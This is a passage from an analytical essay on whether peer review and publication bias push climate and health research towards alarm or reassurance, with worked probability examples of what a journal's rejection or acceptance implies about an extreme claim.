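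Retractions are not a good guide to the overall direction of the bias either. A 2023 paper in the journal *Atmosphere* questioned the link between carbon dioxide and warming, a reassuring and very unconventional claim, and it too passed review. It was retracted in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *'Hot mess' paper questioning CO2 and climate change gets retracted* (2026). That year *Nature* also retracted a paper which had concluded that the atmosphere's growing demand for water made droughts about 40% more severe. Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on 'atmospheric thirst' for calculation errors* (2026) reports that its authors had found a coding error and had already written a revised version. An error can skew a result either way, so this retraction alone does not show that the original was too alarming.

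### The direction in each field

None of these studies took a complete set of research projects and compared how often the alarming and reassuring results were published. The comparisons of drug trials with their unpublished reports come closest, because the unpublished documents show what the articles left out. Michaels sorted climate papers by whether they made the outlook worse, but had no record of the papers that journals rejected. Most of the other evidence concerns the size of effects, so the directions of bias given in the table are inferences from what a larger effect would mean.

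| Field | Direction of the bias | Size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Towards alarm, if it exists | Correction halves the average, from 3.27 to 1.6°C | Weak, because estimates would produce a lopsided funnel without any missing studies |
| Ocean acidification and fish behaviour | Towards alarm | Average effect fell from above 5 to below 0.5 on a logarithmic scale | Strong that early results were too large, weak that missing studies were the main cause |
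| Lead and crime | Towards alarm | Correction shrinks the effect but does not remove it | Moderate |
| Climate change and marine life | No missing null results, direction untested | Abstract effects about twice those in the main text in prominent journals | Moderate on size, none on alarm |
| Side effects in drug trials | Towards reassurance | Articles omit a median of 64% of adverse events, but pooled relative risks seldom change much | Strong on omission, weak on relative risk |
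| Industry-funded safety research | Towards reassurance | For bisphenol A, 0 of 11 industry studies found an effect, against 94 of 104 government-funded ones | Strong that results differ by funder, weaker on how much is due to withheld results |
| Environmental sciences as a whole | Towards larger effects, whether alarming or reassuring | Published effects average about 1.8 times the corrected ones | Moderate on size, none on alarm |

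## Whether published warnings have proved too mild or too severe

Funnel plots could not show whether published estimates of climate sensitivity lean towards alarm, partly because nobody knows the true value exactly. But researchers can now compare many older predictions with what happened. Published predictions should tend to fall short of actual events if reviewers and editors favour caution, and to overshoot them if they favour alarm.

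### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, proposed that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and argued that it biases climate scientists towards understatement, the opposite of the exaggeration that sceptics often accuse them of.

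Their evidence came mostly from earlier comparisons of the IPCC's projections with observations. The panel had most clearly underestimated sea level rise. Its 2001 report projected an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models in the 2007 report had simulated, with record lows in 2007 and 2012. Rain became heavier in already rainy regions sooner than scientists had predicted. Carbon dioxide emissions followed the high end of the panel's scenarios, and the upper ocean had absorbed 50% more heat since 1963 than earlier calculations implied. None of the panel's projections allowed for greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

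Some items on this list are not failed climate predictions. The ocean heat figure corrected an estimate of the past, and the emissions scenarios depended more on economies than on the climate. Leaving out permafrost may make projections too low, but that differs from a forecast that has already proved wrong.

Brysse and colleagues also recorded some warnings that proved too severe. The panel's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and sea-level rise than observers had measured by 2008. The panel was also slightly more confident than a later group of ten experts that humans had already affected the strongest hurricanes. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the range projected in 2001.

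### Why scientists might prefer the milder estimate

Brysse and colleagues traced the bias to values scientists learn in their work, such as restraint and objectivity. A prediction of catastrophe provokes emotion, and a scientist who makes one risks looking unscientific to colleagues. Statistical convention adds to the bias because it sets a stricter limit on false positives than on false negatives.

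Outside critics also push authors toward caution. After the IPCC's 1995 report attributed global warming to human activity, the fossil fuel industry attacked Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the panel's reports, thought the episode had made later authors more cautious. Brysse and colleagues doubted that political attacks were the whole explanation, since the panel draws its authors from many countries. They pointed to a similar reluctance in the dispute over whether a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, which had no obvious political stakes. Many geologists resisted the idea, partly because they were used to explaining the past by gradual change.

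A simpler explanation is that scientists stay close to whatever estimate their field already accepts. Brysse and colleagues objected that this would leave predictions scattered on both sides of the truth. But if the accepted estimate is too low, perhaps because early models left out a process, predictions close to it will be too low as well. A long run of mild predictions could therefore come from one shared mistake rather than from an aversion to drama.

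### The ozone warning and the West Antarctic ice sheet

Brysse and colleagues examined two cases in detail, drawing on interviews with scientists. In January 1992 a NASA expedition found high levels of chlorine monoxide, an ozone-destroying chemical, above the Arctic. NASA announced in February that a major ozone hole could open there in spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds on which the ozone-destroying reactions occur did not form, and no hole appeared.

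Newspapers accused NASA of raising a false alarm. A spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did open over the Arctic.

The 1992 warning was too severe and came out in a press release, so it can't be an example of journals publishing mild predictions, though it does give scientists a reason to be cautious afterwards. The interviews are more direct evidence. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. If he was right, some scientists weren't publishing what they really expected, but he was describing other people's beliefs from memory.

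In the second case, the IPCC had to decide what to say in its 2007 report about the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. Satellites had shown parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the available models simulated. The IPCC could have used the models with warnings attached, made rough estimates by simpler methods, or presented its total as a probable minimum. Instead, it assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant and did not try to forecast any acceleration. It published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for sea-level rise by 2100, with a note explaining the omission. Soon afterwards, individual scientists produced estimates as high as 2 metres.

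Several authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues thought it too cautious, but they acknowledged that it was too early to know whether the range was too low.

### Hansen on reticence

The climate scientist James Hansen, then at NASA, had already criticised the same report. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalled a court case in which a lawyer for carmakers asked him to name glaciologists who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not immediately name one, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned in private.

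Hansen suspected what he called the "John Mercer effect", after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists did better at winning research money. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper.

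Hansen wrote that journals accept papers more readily if they "do not push too far" and carry plenty of caveats. He gave no acceptance figures and admitted he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. His examples suggest that journals were not the main obstacle, since *Nature* published Mercer's warning and *Science* published the 1981 paper. The penalties he described came from a funder and from colleagues' opinions. This fits the evidence that unusual proposals tend to fare worse in grant competitions than unusual manuscripts do at journals.

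Hansen also offered an alarming figure for sea level. Suppose ice sheets add 1 centimetre in the decade from 2005 to 2015, and the amount doubles every decade after that:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres by 2095

He presented the doubling time as an illustration, though he was confident that it was better than assuming a steady rate. *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011) later noted that a steady rise to 5 metres would imply a "clearly preposterous" half-metre rise within the decade. With doubling, most of the rise would instead come at the end.

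This makes the forecast very hard to check early. If the amount doubled every twenty years instead, ice sheets would add about 52 centimetres by 2095, a tenth as much, but by 2025 the two forecasts would differ by just 6 millimetres.

Mercer's warning is also hard to judge because accounts of it differ on timing. According to BioEd Online, he suggested that the sea could surge by more than 5 metres within 50 years, which would mean by 2028. That prediction has almost certainly failed. Hansen's summary of the same paper gives no date, and if Mercer set none, it is too early to say whether he was wrong.

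### The reply that dramatic predictions do appear

In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt called the examples "weak tea" as evidence of a bias against drama. Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen at NASA, thought the ice sheet case showed a preference for numbers over qualitative judgement, and that the lesson of the ozone case was to state more clearly what a forecast depends on.

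Schmidt replied with counterexamples. Peter Wadhams and Wieslaw Maslowski had confidently predicted that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear, which Schmidt said they based only on extending a curve. He and others criticised those forecasts because they lacked a physical basis, not because they were frightening. In 2008, Noel Keenlyside and colleagues had made a dramatic but reassuring prediction of imminent global cooling. Schmidt himself had helped make a dramatic prediction of Arctic ozone loss in 2005, and that prediction had turned out well.

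Brysse and colleagues had proposed only a tendency, which these examples of dramatic predictions do not disprove. A colleague who signed himself Stefan made this point in the comments below Schmidt's post. He thought such forecasters were exceptions, and that scientists who risk bold claims face ridicule and lose credibility. He also suspected that writing by consensus pulls reports towards claims that all the contributors can accept.

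Schmidt complained that the idea of scientific reticence is hard to debunk, because reticent scientists will not admit to being reticent. Anonymous surveys could partly solve this problem by letting researchers compare scientists' private estimates with what the same scientists had published.

### How projections of warming turned out

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, came closer to a systematic check. They searched for papers published before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide levels. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections, added the main projection from each of the IPCC's first three reports, and compared all 17 with temperatures up to 2017.

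Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the gap between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. Hansen's group produced five of the 17. Two of those projected too much warming and two too little, although one of each came from scenarios Hansen had intended as extremes.

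A climate model can go wrong because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than its authors assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Forcing is the extra heat that human activity traps, and the figure for a doubling of carbon dioxide is again 3.7. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from a forcing of 1.2, but the world warmed by 0.4°C because the forcing rose by only 0.8. The projection was 50% too high, but the model was right about how much warming a given forcing causes, because both pairs of numbers work out to 1.85°C per doubling. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Of the other three, two were too sensitive and one was not sensitive enough.

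NASA summarised the result as no evidence of systematic error in either direction. That counts against a strong bias towards either caution or alarm, at least for average temperature. The study could have missed smaller biases, because many of the confidence intervals were wide and several projections came from the same model, leaving fewer than 17 independent tests. Schmidt, a co-author, had an interest in showing that climate models work, though the group released its data and code.

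Some of the successes involved luck. Several models from the 1970s were too sensitive because they ignored how the deep ocean delays atmospheric warming. They also included only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. RealClimate (2019) called J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection the most accurate of the early ones, but described its success as "somewhat fortuitous".

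### Sea level and sea ice

The IPCC's sea-level projections have fared better in later comparisons than in Brysse and colleagues' assessment. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 check of the panel's second report, from 1996. The report projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. Slangen (2022) found the projections in the panel's 2013 report "highly consistent" with observed changes between 2007 and 2018.

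The 1996 projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other sources, such as the expansion of warming water, by more than a centimetre. Hansen and Brysse may therefore have been right about the ice sheets even though the total was nearly correct. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), by ICCI, a network that campaigns to protect the world's ice, summarises a paper which warns that models still cannot adequately capture some ice sheet processes. That warning concerns the rest of the century, so nobody can test it yet.

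Predictions about Arctic sea ice erred in both directions. The models in the IPCC's 2007 report underestimated the ice loss of the following years, while the individual scientists who predicted that the ice would soon vanish overestimated it. Whether the warnings seem too cautious or alarmist therefore depends on which predictions one examines.

### Alleged false alarms about health and the environment

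The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume on early warnings examined excessive alarm beyond climate science. In a chapter titled *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation, and judged only four to be false alarms.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
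| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. In the swine flu case, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population after an outbreak at an army base. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated, and the vaccine killed some of them and made others ill.

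Hansen and Tickner's low count of false alarms depends heavily on their definition. They counted a case only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected danger did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't qualify because no government restricted the vaccine, even though large studies found no link. The definition makes sense for studying regulation, but it leaves out some of the clearest examples of warnings that were false.

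Requiring strong evidence of safety also keeps the number of false alarms down, because such evidence is rare. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The four false alarms make up less than 5% of the 88 cases, or 12.5% of the 32 that remain after excluding the unsettled and mixed ones. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false too would raise the share to 35% (15 of 43), although some of them may have been justified.

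Critics often used a looser definition. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied many of the 88 cases, included scares in which people had exaggerated a very small risk. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests. A critic could accept that this damage occurred and still think the original warnings were too severe.

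Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, found many more false alarms in a different list. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971 from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from government officials or campaign groups. This is mildly encouraging for people who rely on established research, but Mazur compared the sources of news stories and did not test peer review itself.

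### Hindsight and consensus

Lists of this kind can be skewed by hindsight. Suppose scientists make 100 unbiased forecasts, of which 50 turn out too mild and 50 too severe. A writer who believes scientists are timid can fill an article with ten accurate examples from the first group, and one who believes they are alarmist can do the same with the second. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they had covered only a small share of climate projections, and the comparisons they relied on used overlapping data.

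Whether a warning appears too mild or too severe depends as much on which report is checked as on the topic. For sea level, the 2001 projection appears too mild, while those of 1996 and 2013 appear reasonably accurate. The result also depends on when the projection is checked. In 2008 the 1990 report appeared to have overestimated warming, but when Hausfather and colleagues compared projections with temperatures up to 2017, allowing for uncertainty, its projection was not among the seven that missed.

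The European agency's list has the same weakness in reverse. It contains only warnings that somebody had already called false, so it cannot show what share of all warnings are false. It also does not support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because the agency chose its missed dangers separately, as examples of governments acting too late.

Consensus reports are also hard to use as evidence about peer review. A journal paper has to satisfy an editor and a few reviewers, whereas the IPCC's authors have to agree on a single account of thousands of papers. They may drop an extreme estimate that several of them privately think plausible. Hansen accepted this caution as an asset that gave the panel its authority, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences for a separate, plainly written report on the ice sheets.

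The ice sheet case suggests that journals were less cautious than the panel. Stefan Rahmstorf had published a projection of about 1 metre of sea level rise in *Science* in 2007, and higher estimates followed. Peer review may still have contributed indirectly to the panel's caution. Brysse and colleagues report that the panel's authors decided against rough estimates partly because the relevant studies had not yet passed review. A frightening result can miss the deadline for an assessment even if a journal later accepts it, and the next assessment may be years away.

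### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a complete list of predictions, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Hausfather and colleagues did something close to this for temperature. For health hazards, researchers could take every paper published in a set of journals between 1970 and 2000 whose prediction included a number and a date. They would record each prediction's exact wording before looking up the outcome, and note whether it was more or less alarming than the usual estimate at the time.

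False alarms have to count as well as successes. *Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts*, a study of economic forecasting, argues that people who correctly predict recessions deserve less credit if they also gave false warnings. The same applies to predictions that nothing bad will happen.

For numerical forecasts, a simple score would be:

miss = (actual harm − predicted harm) ÷ standard error of the prediction

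A positive score means the prediction was too mild. If a paper predicted 200 deaths with a standard error of 50, and 250 people died, it would score +1. With no bias, the scores should average about zero. If each prediction stated its uncertainty correctly, about 90 independent predictions would usually be enough to detect an average score 0.3 away from zero. Many more would be needed if scientists had been overconfident or had based several predictions on the same model.

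Since a single outcome reveals so little, researchers could group warnings about one-off events by the probability given. If 100 warnings each gave a 10% chance of disaster, about ten disasters should have followed. Twenty-five would suggest the warnings were too mild, and two that they were too severe. Researchers cannot score the many published warnings in which the only claim is that something "could" happen.

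Some warnings also change the outcome they predict. If a government bans a solvent after a prediction of 3,000 deaths, the deaths may never occur even though the prediction was sound. To judge the prediction, researchers would have to estimate how many people would have died at the exposure it assumed, much as Hausfather and colleagues allowed for differences in emissions.

If published predictions proved too mild, that would not show that reviewers had removed the alarming ones, since the whole field might have made the same mistake. Researchers would also need to examine the predictions that journals rejected. If those were more severe than the published ones and closer to what happened, peer review would have been filtering out good warnings. If they were just as mild, the error would have come from what scientists believed or were willing to submit.

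## What a rejection says about whether an extreme claim is true

A rejection from a selective journal is very weak evidence about whether a claim is true. Readers rarely see rejected forecasts, but they often hear that a journal turned one down, usually from its disappointed author. Some take the rejection as strong evidence that the claim is false, and others as strong evidence that the author has found something the field would prefer not to hear.

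### How far one rejection should move a reader

Suppose 1,000 papers each argue that a chemical most toxicologists consider safe does serious harm, and that 50 of these claims are true and 950 are false. A reader who knows nothing else about a paper should give its claim a 5% chance of being true. If a journal accepts 20% of the papers with true claims and 10% of those with false ones, it will accept 10 true claims and 95 false ones, and reject 40 true claims and 855 false ones.

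About 4.5% of the rejected claims are true (40 of 895), compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones (10 of 105). Rejection should therefore lower the reader's estimate only from 5% to 4.5%, while acceptance should nearly double it. Even so, about nine in ten accepted claims are false, because most of the claims were false to begin with.

The general rule follows from the same count. Before the decision, the odds were 50 true claims to 950 false ones. The rejected pile contains 80% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, so its odds are 50 × 0.8 to 950 × 0.9. For any claim and any journal:

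odds after rejection = odds before × (chance of rejection if the claim is true ÷ chance of rejection if it is false)

The part in brackets is a likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, which is too close to 1 to change the probability of the claim much. The same rule works for acceptance if the brackets contain the chances of acceptance instead, which gives a ratio of 20% ÷ 10%, or 2. The table applies the rule to three imaginary journals, starting each time from a 5% chance that the claim is true.

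| Share of true claims accepted | Share of false claims accepted | Chance the claim is true after rejection | Chance the claim is true after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 4% | 2% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The journal that accepts 4% of true claims and 2% of false ones has editors who are hostile to all extreme claims. They reject 96% of the true ones and 98% of the false ones, so readers learn almost nothing from a rejection. Acceptance is as informative as before, because a true claim is still twice as likely as a false one to be accepted. A critic who shows that journals reject nearly all dissent has therefore given readers a reason to ignore rejections, but not to believe the dissenters.

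Rejection counts in a claim's favour only if the journal accepts false claims more often than true ones, as when it accepts 10% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A preference for very large effects could produce this pattern, because mistakes can produce effects far bigger than real ones. So could reviewers who want to hide a danger. If a solvent's makers knew from their own tests that it damaged kidneys, and journals sent them papers on it to review, they would argue hardest against the papers that correctly reported the damage. A general prejudice against dissent would not produce the pattern, since it would keep out false claims too.

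Even then the effect is small. If a journal accepted 10% of false claims and no true ones, a rejection would raise the chance that a claim is true only from 5% to 5.5%. A rejection is also unlikely to lower the odds by much. For one rejection to halve them, the journal would have to accept at least half of the true claims it received, and few prestigious journals accept that large a share of any kind of submission.

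Researchers do not appear to have measured how often journals accept true extreme claims and how often they accept false ones. The two rates may be fairly close, since two committees reviewing the same conference papers often disagreed. The rates also depend on the quality of the papers, because a journal can be right to reject a careless study even if its claim is true.

### Five rejections

Suppose five journals each accept 20% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and all five reject the same paper. If they decided independently, the ratios multiply:

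(0.8 ÷ 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.55

The chance that the claim is true falls from 5% to about 2.8%. Five rejections by journals that accept 4% of true claims and 2% of false ones would lower it only to 4.5%, and five by journals that accept 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones would raise it to 6.5%.

However, toxicology journals don't make independent decisions, because they draw on the same specialists, who trained on the same textbooks. In the extreme case, all five editors consult the same two reviewers, who never change their minds. The first rejection then makes the other four certain, so those four add no information and the chance stays at 4.5%. Most real cases probably lie between 2.8% and 4.5%. Rejections from a toxicology journal, a statistics journal and a general medical journal should lower the chance more than three from toxicology journals, because their reviewers are less likely to share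 a mistake.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence when an author keeps resubmitting. If an author is willing to try twenty independent journals of the same kind, a true claim has a 99% chance of acceptance somewhere and a false one has an 88% chance. A reader who learns only that the paper was eventually published should raise their estimate that the claim is true from 5% to 5.6%. If all twenty journals had rejected it, the estimate should fall to 0.5%. The philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) also argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that passing review somewhere reveals little about a paper's quality, because there are so many journals with such different standards.

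The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each member of a jury is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority vote is more reliable than a single member. For example, if each reviewer has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, a majority vote of three reviewers is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right about 85% of the time. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use this theorem to argue that many readers should review each paper in public, instead of two or three in private.

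The theorem is least safe to apply to extreme claims. If a whole field is mistaken about something, its specialists may judge papers on that subject correctly less than half the time. If each reviewer had a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 25 would be right only about 15% of the time, so adding reviewers would make the verdict less accurate. Arvan and colleagues also offer a version in which each reviewer's idea of a good paper differs from the shared one by some personal bias. These biases cancel out in a large group if they are independent and lean in no particular direction. A conviction held by nearly every toxicologist would bias them all the same way, so it would not cancel out.

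### Claims that journals never received

A claim can be missing from journals because editors rejected it, because the author never submitted it, or because nobody did the study. The economists Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, give a formula for what a reader should infer when nothing has appeared. For a claim that is either true or false, it becomes:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − q × share of true claims accepted) ÷ (1 − q × share of false claims accepted)

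Here q is the chance that someone did the study and submitted it. If q is 1, the absence of a published paper means that the journal rejected one. With a journal that accepts 20% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the reader's estimate that the claim is true then falls from 5% to 4.5%, as before. If q is 0.1, the estimate falls only to 4.95%, and if q is 0, it stays at 5%.

People who say "if this were true, it would be in the journals" are assuming that q and the acceptance rate for true claims are both high, and sometimes they are. Suppose someone claims that a common solvent sends half of the workers who use it to hospital within a month. Factory doctors everywhere would notice, and journals would want their reports. If there were a 95% chance of finding such reports in print when the claim was true, and a 5% chance of finding similar ones when it was false, finding none should reduce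 a 5% belief in the claim to about 0.3%. But a lack of reports is almost no evidence against a claim that the solvent causes a rare disease after thirty years if nobody has followed workers for that long.

An author's decision not to submit can also be evidence about whether a claim is true. Suppose half of the people with true claims avoid journals, compared with three-quarters of those with false ones, because authors with weak evidence expect to be rejected. Learning that an author never submitted should then lower the estimate from 5% to 3.4%, a bigger drop than a rejection would cause. But if authors avoid journals because they write for a different audience or want to publish quickly, the two shares may be about equal, and the estimate should stay at about 5%.

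### What reviewers' reasons add

An editor's decision combines many judgements, and only some of them concern whether the claim is true. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common criteria by how well reviewers can check them when they review a paper. Reviewers can usually tell from the manuscript whether its reporting is complete, and can partly check whether the work is sound and whether others could reproduce it. Wang and colleagues think there is no reliable standard for novelty, importance, clarity or fit with the journal when the decision is made. If the only reason an editor gives for rejecting a paper is that it would not interest the journal's readers, the rejection should not change how much we believe its claim.

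A reviewer's objection that the claim contradicts accepted toxicology should also change the reader's estimate little. The estimate was only 5% because most toxicologists think the chemical is safe. Lowering it again because a reviewer repeats this opinion would count the same evidence twice.

A specific, checkable error matters much more. The toxicologist in the earlier example gave a solvent a 1% chance of damaging kidneys and moved to 9% after reading a study that found harm. If a reviewer discovers that the researchers had swapped the records of exposed and unexposed workers, the toxicologist should discard the study and go back to 1%, because the error removes the study's support for the claim without refuting it. The estimate should go lower only if the corrected records are evidence of safety.

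A rejection can even make a claim more believable, depending on the reviewers' reasons. Three hostile specialists might search a paper for mistakes, find none, and reject it anyway because they cannot believe the result. If such a search would find no mistakes for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a reader who gave the claim a 5% chance of being true should raise that to 9.5%. Acceptance by a journal that accepts 20% of true claims and 10% of false ones would justify the same increase. Hostile reviewers may also be the best at finding mistakes, since Mahoney's referees noticed an accidental typing mistake far more often when the paper's result contradicted their beliefs than when it agreed with them.

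Most readers never see the reasons for a rejection, because journals usually keep reviews private. When a rejected author submits elsewhere, the new editor normally starts without the old reports. Arvan and colleagues describe two cases in which the objections were public. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, put a paper online called *An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything*. Physicists discussed it on blogs and in further papers, and came to agree that it was flawed. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians publicly identified and debated possible flaws for years before a journal accepted the work in 2020. For anyone who could follow it, that debate was better evidence about the proof than the journal's decision.

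Wang and colleagues propose that a reviewer's criticism of a paper should not count directly as a vote to reject it. Someone else would first check whether the objection was clear and supported by evidence, and the author could challenge it. A reviewer who simply did not believe a conclusion would then have less influence than one who found an error. The proposal would help less with a forecast for 2060, where the main objection is often to an assumption that nobody can yet check.

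### The Galileo argument

Researchers whose papers are rejected often point out that people laughed at Galileo too. There are many modern examples of influential work being rejected. Arvan and colleagues cite Joshua Gans and George Shepherd's 1994 collection of classic economics articles, some by Nobel Prize winners, that leading journals had turned down.

Such a list shows that journals reject some important work. To learn what a rejection implies, one also has to count the rejected work that was wrong. In the example of 1,000 papers, the journal rejected 40 true claims and 855 false ones. A historian could write an accurate book about the 40 true claims that left out the false ones. A rejected claim picked at random would still have less than a one-in-twenty chance of being true.

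Galileo is also an odd example of someone blocked by review before publication. Church censors licensed his book, which was published in 1632, and the Inquisition convicted him over it in 1633. His case is better evidence that powerful people can punish someone for a correct claim than that they can keep the claim out of print.

A more careful version of the argument is that reviewers judge unfamiliar ideas so badly that their verdicts are uninformative. If so, the rejected author can ask readers to ignore the rejection, which returns their estimate of the probability that the claim is true to 5%. To raise it above 5%, the author has to argue that false extreme claims pass review more often than true ones.

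Authors who argue that a rejection supports their claim must also accept that an acceptance would count against it. At a journal that accepts 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, acceptance lowers the chance that a claim is true from about 5% to 2.6%. Most of these authors would probably still welcome an acceptance and publicize it, which suggests that they don't really believe the journal works this way.

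### Counting every decision in a claim's favour

Some people become more confident in a claim when a journal rejects it, because rejection shows that the establishment is frightened, and also when a journal accepts it, because even the establishment has had to admit the truth. Probability rules this out. Before a decision, a reader's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates that could follow it:

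estimate before = (chance of acceptance × estimate after acceptance) + (chance of rejection × estimate after rejection)

If a claim has a 5% chance of being true, a journal that accepts 20% of true claims and 10% of false ones has a 10.5% chance of accepting it and an 89.5% chance of rejecting it. Acceptance raises the estimate to 9.5%, and rejection lowers it to about 4.5%. Weighted by the chance of each decision, these average to the original 5%. So if acceptance raises the estimate, rejection has to lower it at least slightly. A reader who expects to become more confident whatever the editor decides has no reason to wait for the decision and no grounds for the extra confidence.

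The mistake is dangerous because it accumulates. Suppose a believer doubles the odds that a claim is true after every acceptance, which would be right at a journal that favours true claims, and multiplies them by 1.06 after every rejection, which would be right at one that favours false claims. Starting from a probability of 5%, the believer would consider the claim more likely than not after 51 straight rejections, and much sooner if a few journals accepted it. The believer would become convinced if the paper were submitted often enough, even if editors made their decisions at random.

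Critics of alarming claims can make the same mistake in reverse. A sceptic may say that a rejected climate paper must have been bad, but that an accepted one only shows that editors enjoy frightening people. If editors accepted true and false warnings at the same rate, they would also reject them at the same rate, so a rejection would not be evidence against a claim either. A reader can avoid both mistakes by estimating, before learning the verdict, how often the journal would accept the claim if it were true and how often if it were false.

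### Why a journal might rightly favour surprising results

Frankel and Kasy asked how a journal should choose what to publish if it exists to help people make decisions. In their model, the public has an initial belief about some quantity, such as how much harm a solvent does. A researcher may then submit a study. If the journal publishes it, the public updates its belief and chooses a policy to match. Publication also has a downside, partly because it draws attention away from other papers.

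A result that would leave the policy unchanged isn't worth that cost, so the journal should publish the results that move beliefs furthest. When both the initial belief and the study's error follow bell curves, the best estimate moves by:

change in belief = (study's estimate − initial estimate) × V ÷ (V + S²)

V is the variance of the initial belief, which measures how unsure the public was, and S is the study's standard error. Suppose regulators expect the solvent to cause no extra kidney disease, with a standard deviation of one case a year per thousand workers. A study estimates two extra cases. If its standard error is 1, the regulators' best estimate should move from zero to 1. If the standard error is 0.5, the estimate should move to 1.6, and if it is 2, only to 0.4. If a study that moves the estimate by less than 0.8 isn't worth publishing, the journal should accept the study in the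 first two situations but not the third.

Frankel and Kasy measure a result's distance from what people expected, rather than from zero as the usual test of statistical significance does. If everyone believed that the solvent caused three extra cases, a precise study that found none would be surprising and well worth publishing.

The best publication rule also depends on the decision the results will inform. If regulators are setting an exposure limit, which they can move up or down, the journal should publish surprises in both directions. If they are only deciding whether to ban the solvent, and will leave it on sale by default, the journal should publish results strong enough to justify a ban, because reassuring results would not change the decision. A journal serving these regulators well would therefore print mostly alarming findings, even if its editors had no wish to frighten anyone.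 If the solvent were already banned, the same reasoning would favour reassuring findings.

Frankel and Kasy prove that if the chance of publication depends at all on a study's result, published estimates will no longer be right on average. The usual margins of error can also fail completely. If the solvent does nothing and the journal publishes only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, no published 95% confidence interval will contain the true value.

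A reader therefore has to discount a striking estimate. In the example with a standard error of 1, the study reported two extra cases, but a regulator who had expected none should combine that result with the initial belief and conclude that the best estimate is one. This adjustment is enough for a single study. When several teams have studied the same question and the journal has printed only the most surprising answers, the reader also has to allow for the unpublished ones. If the journal has printed nothing on a question, it is a little more likely that someone studied it and found roughly what everyone expected.

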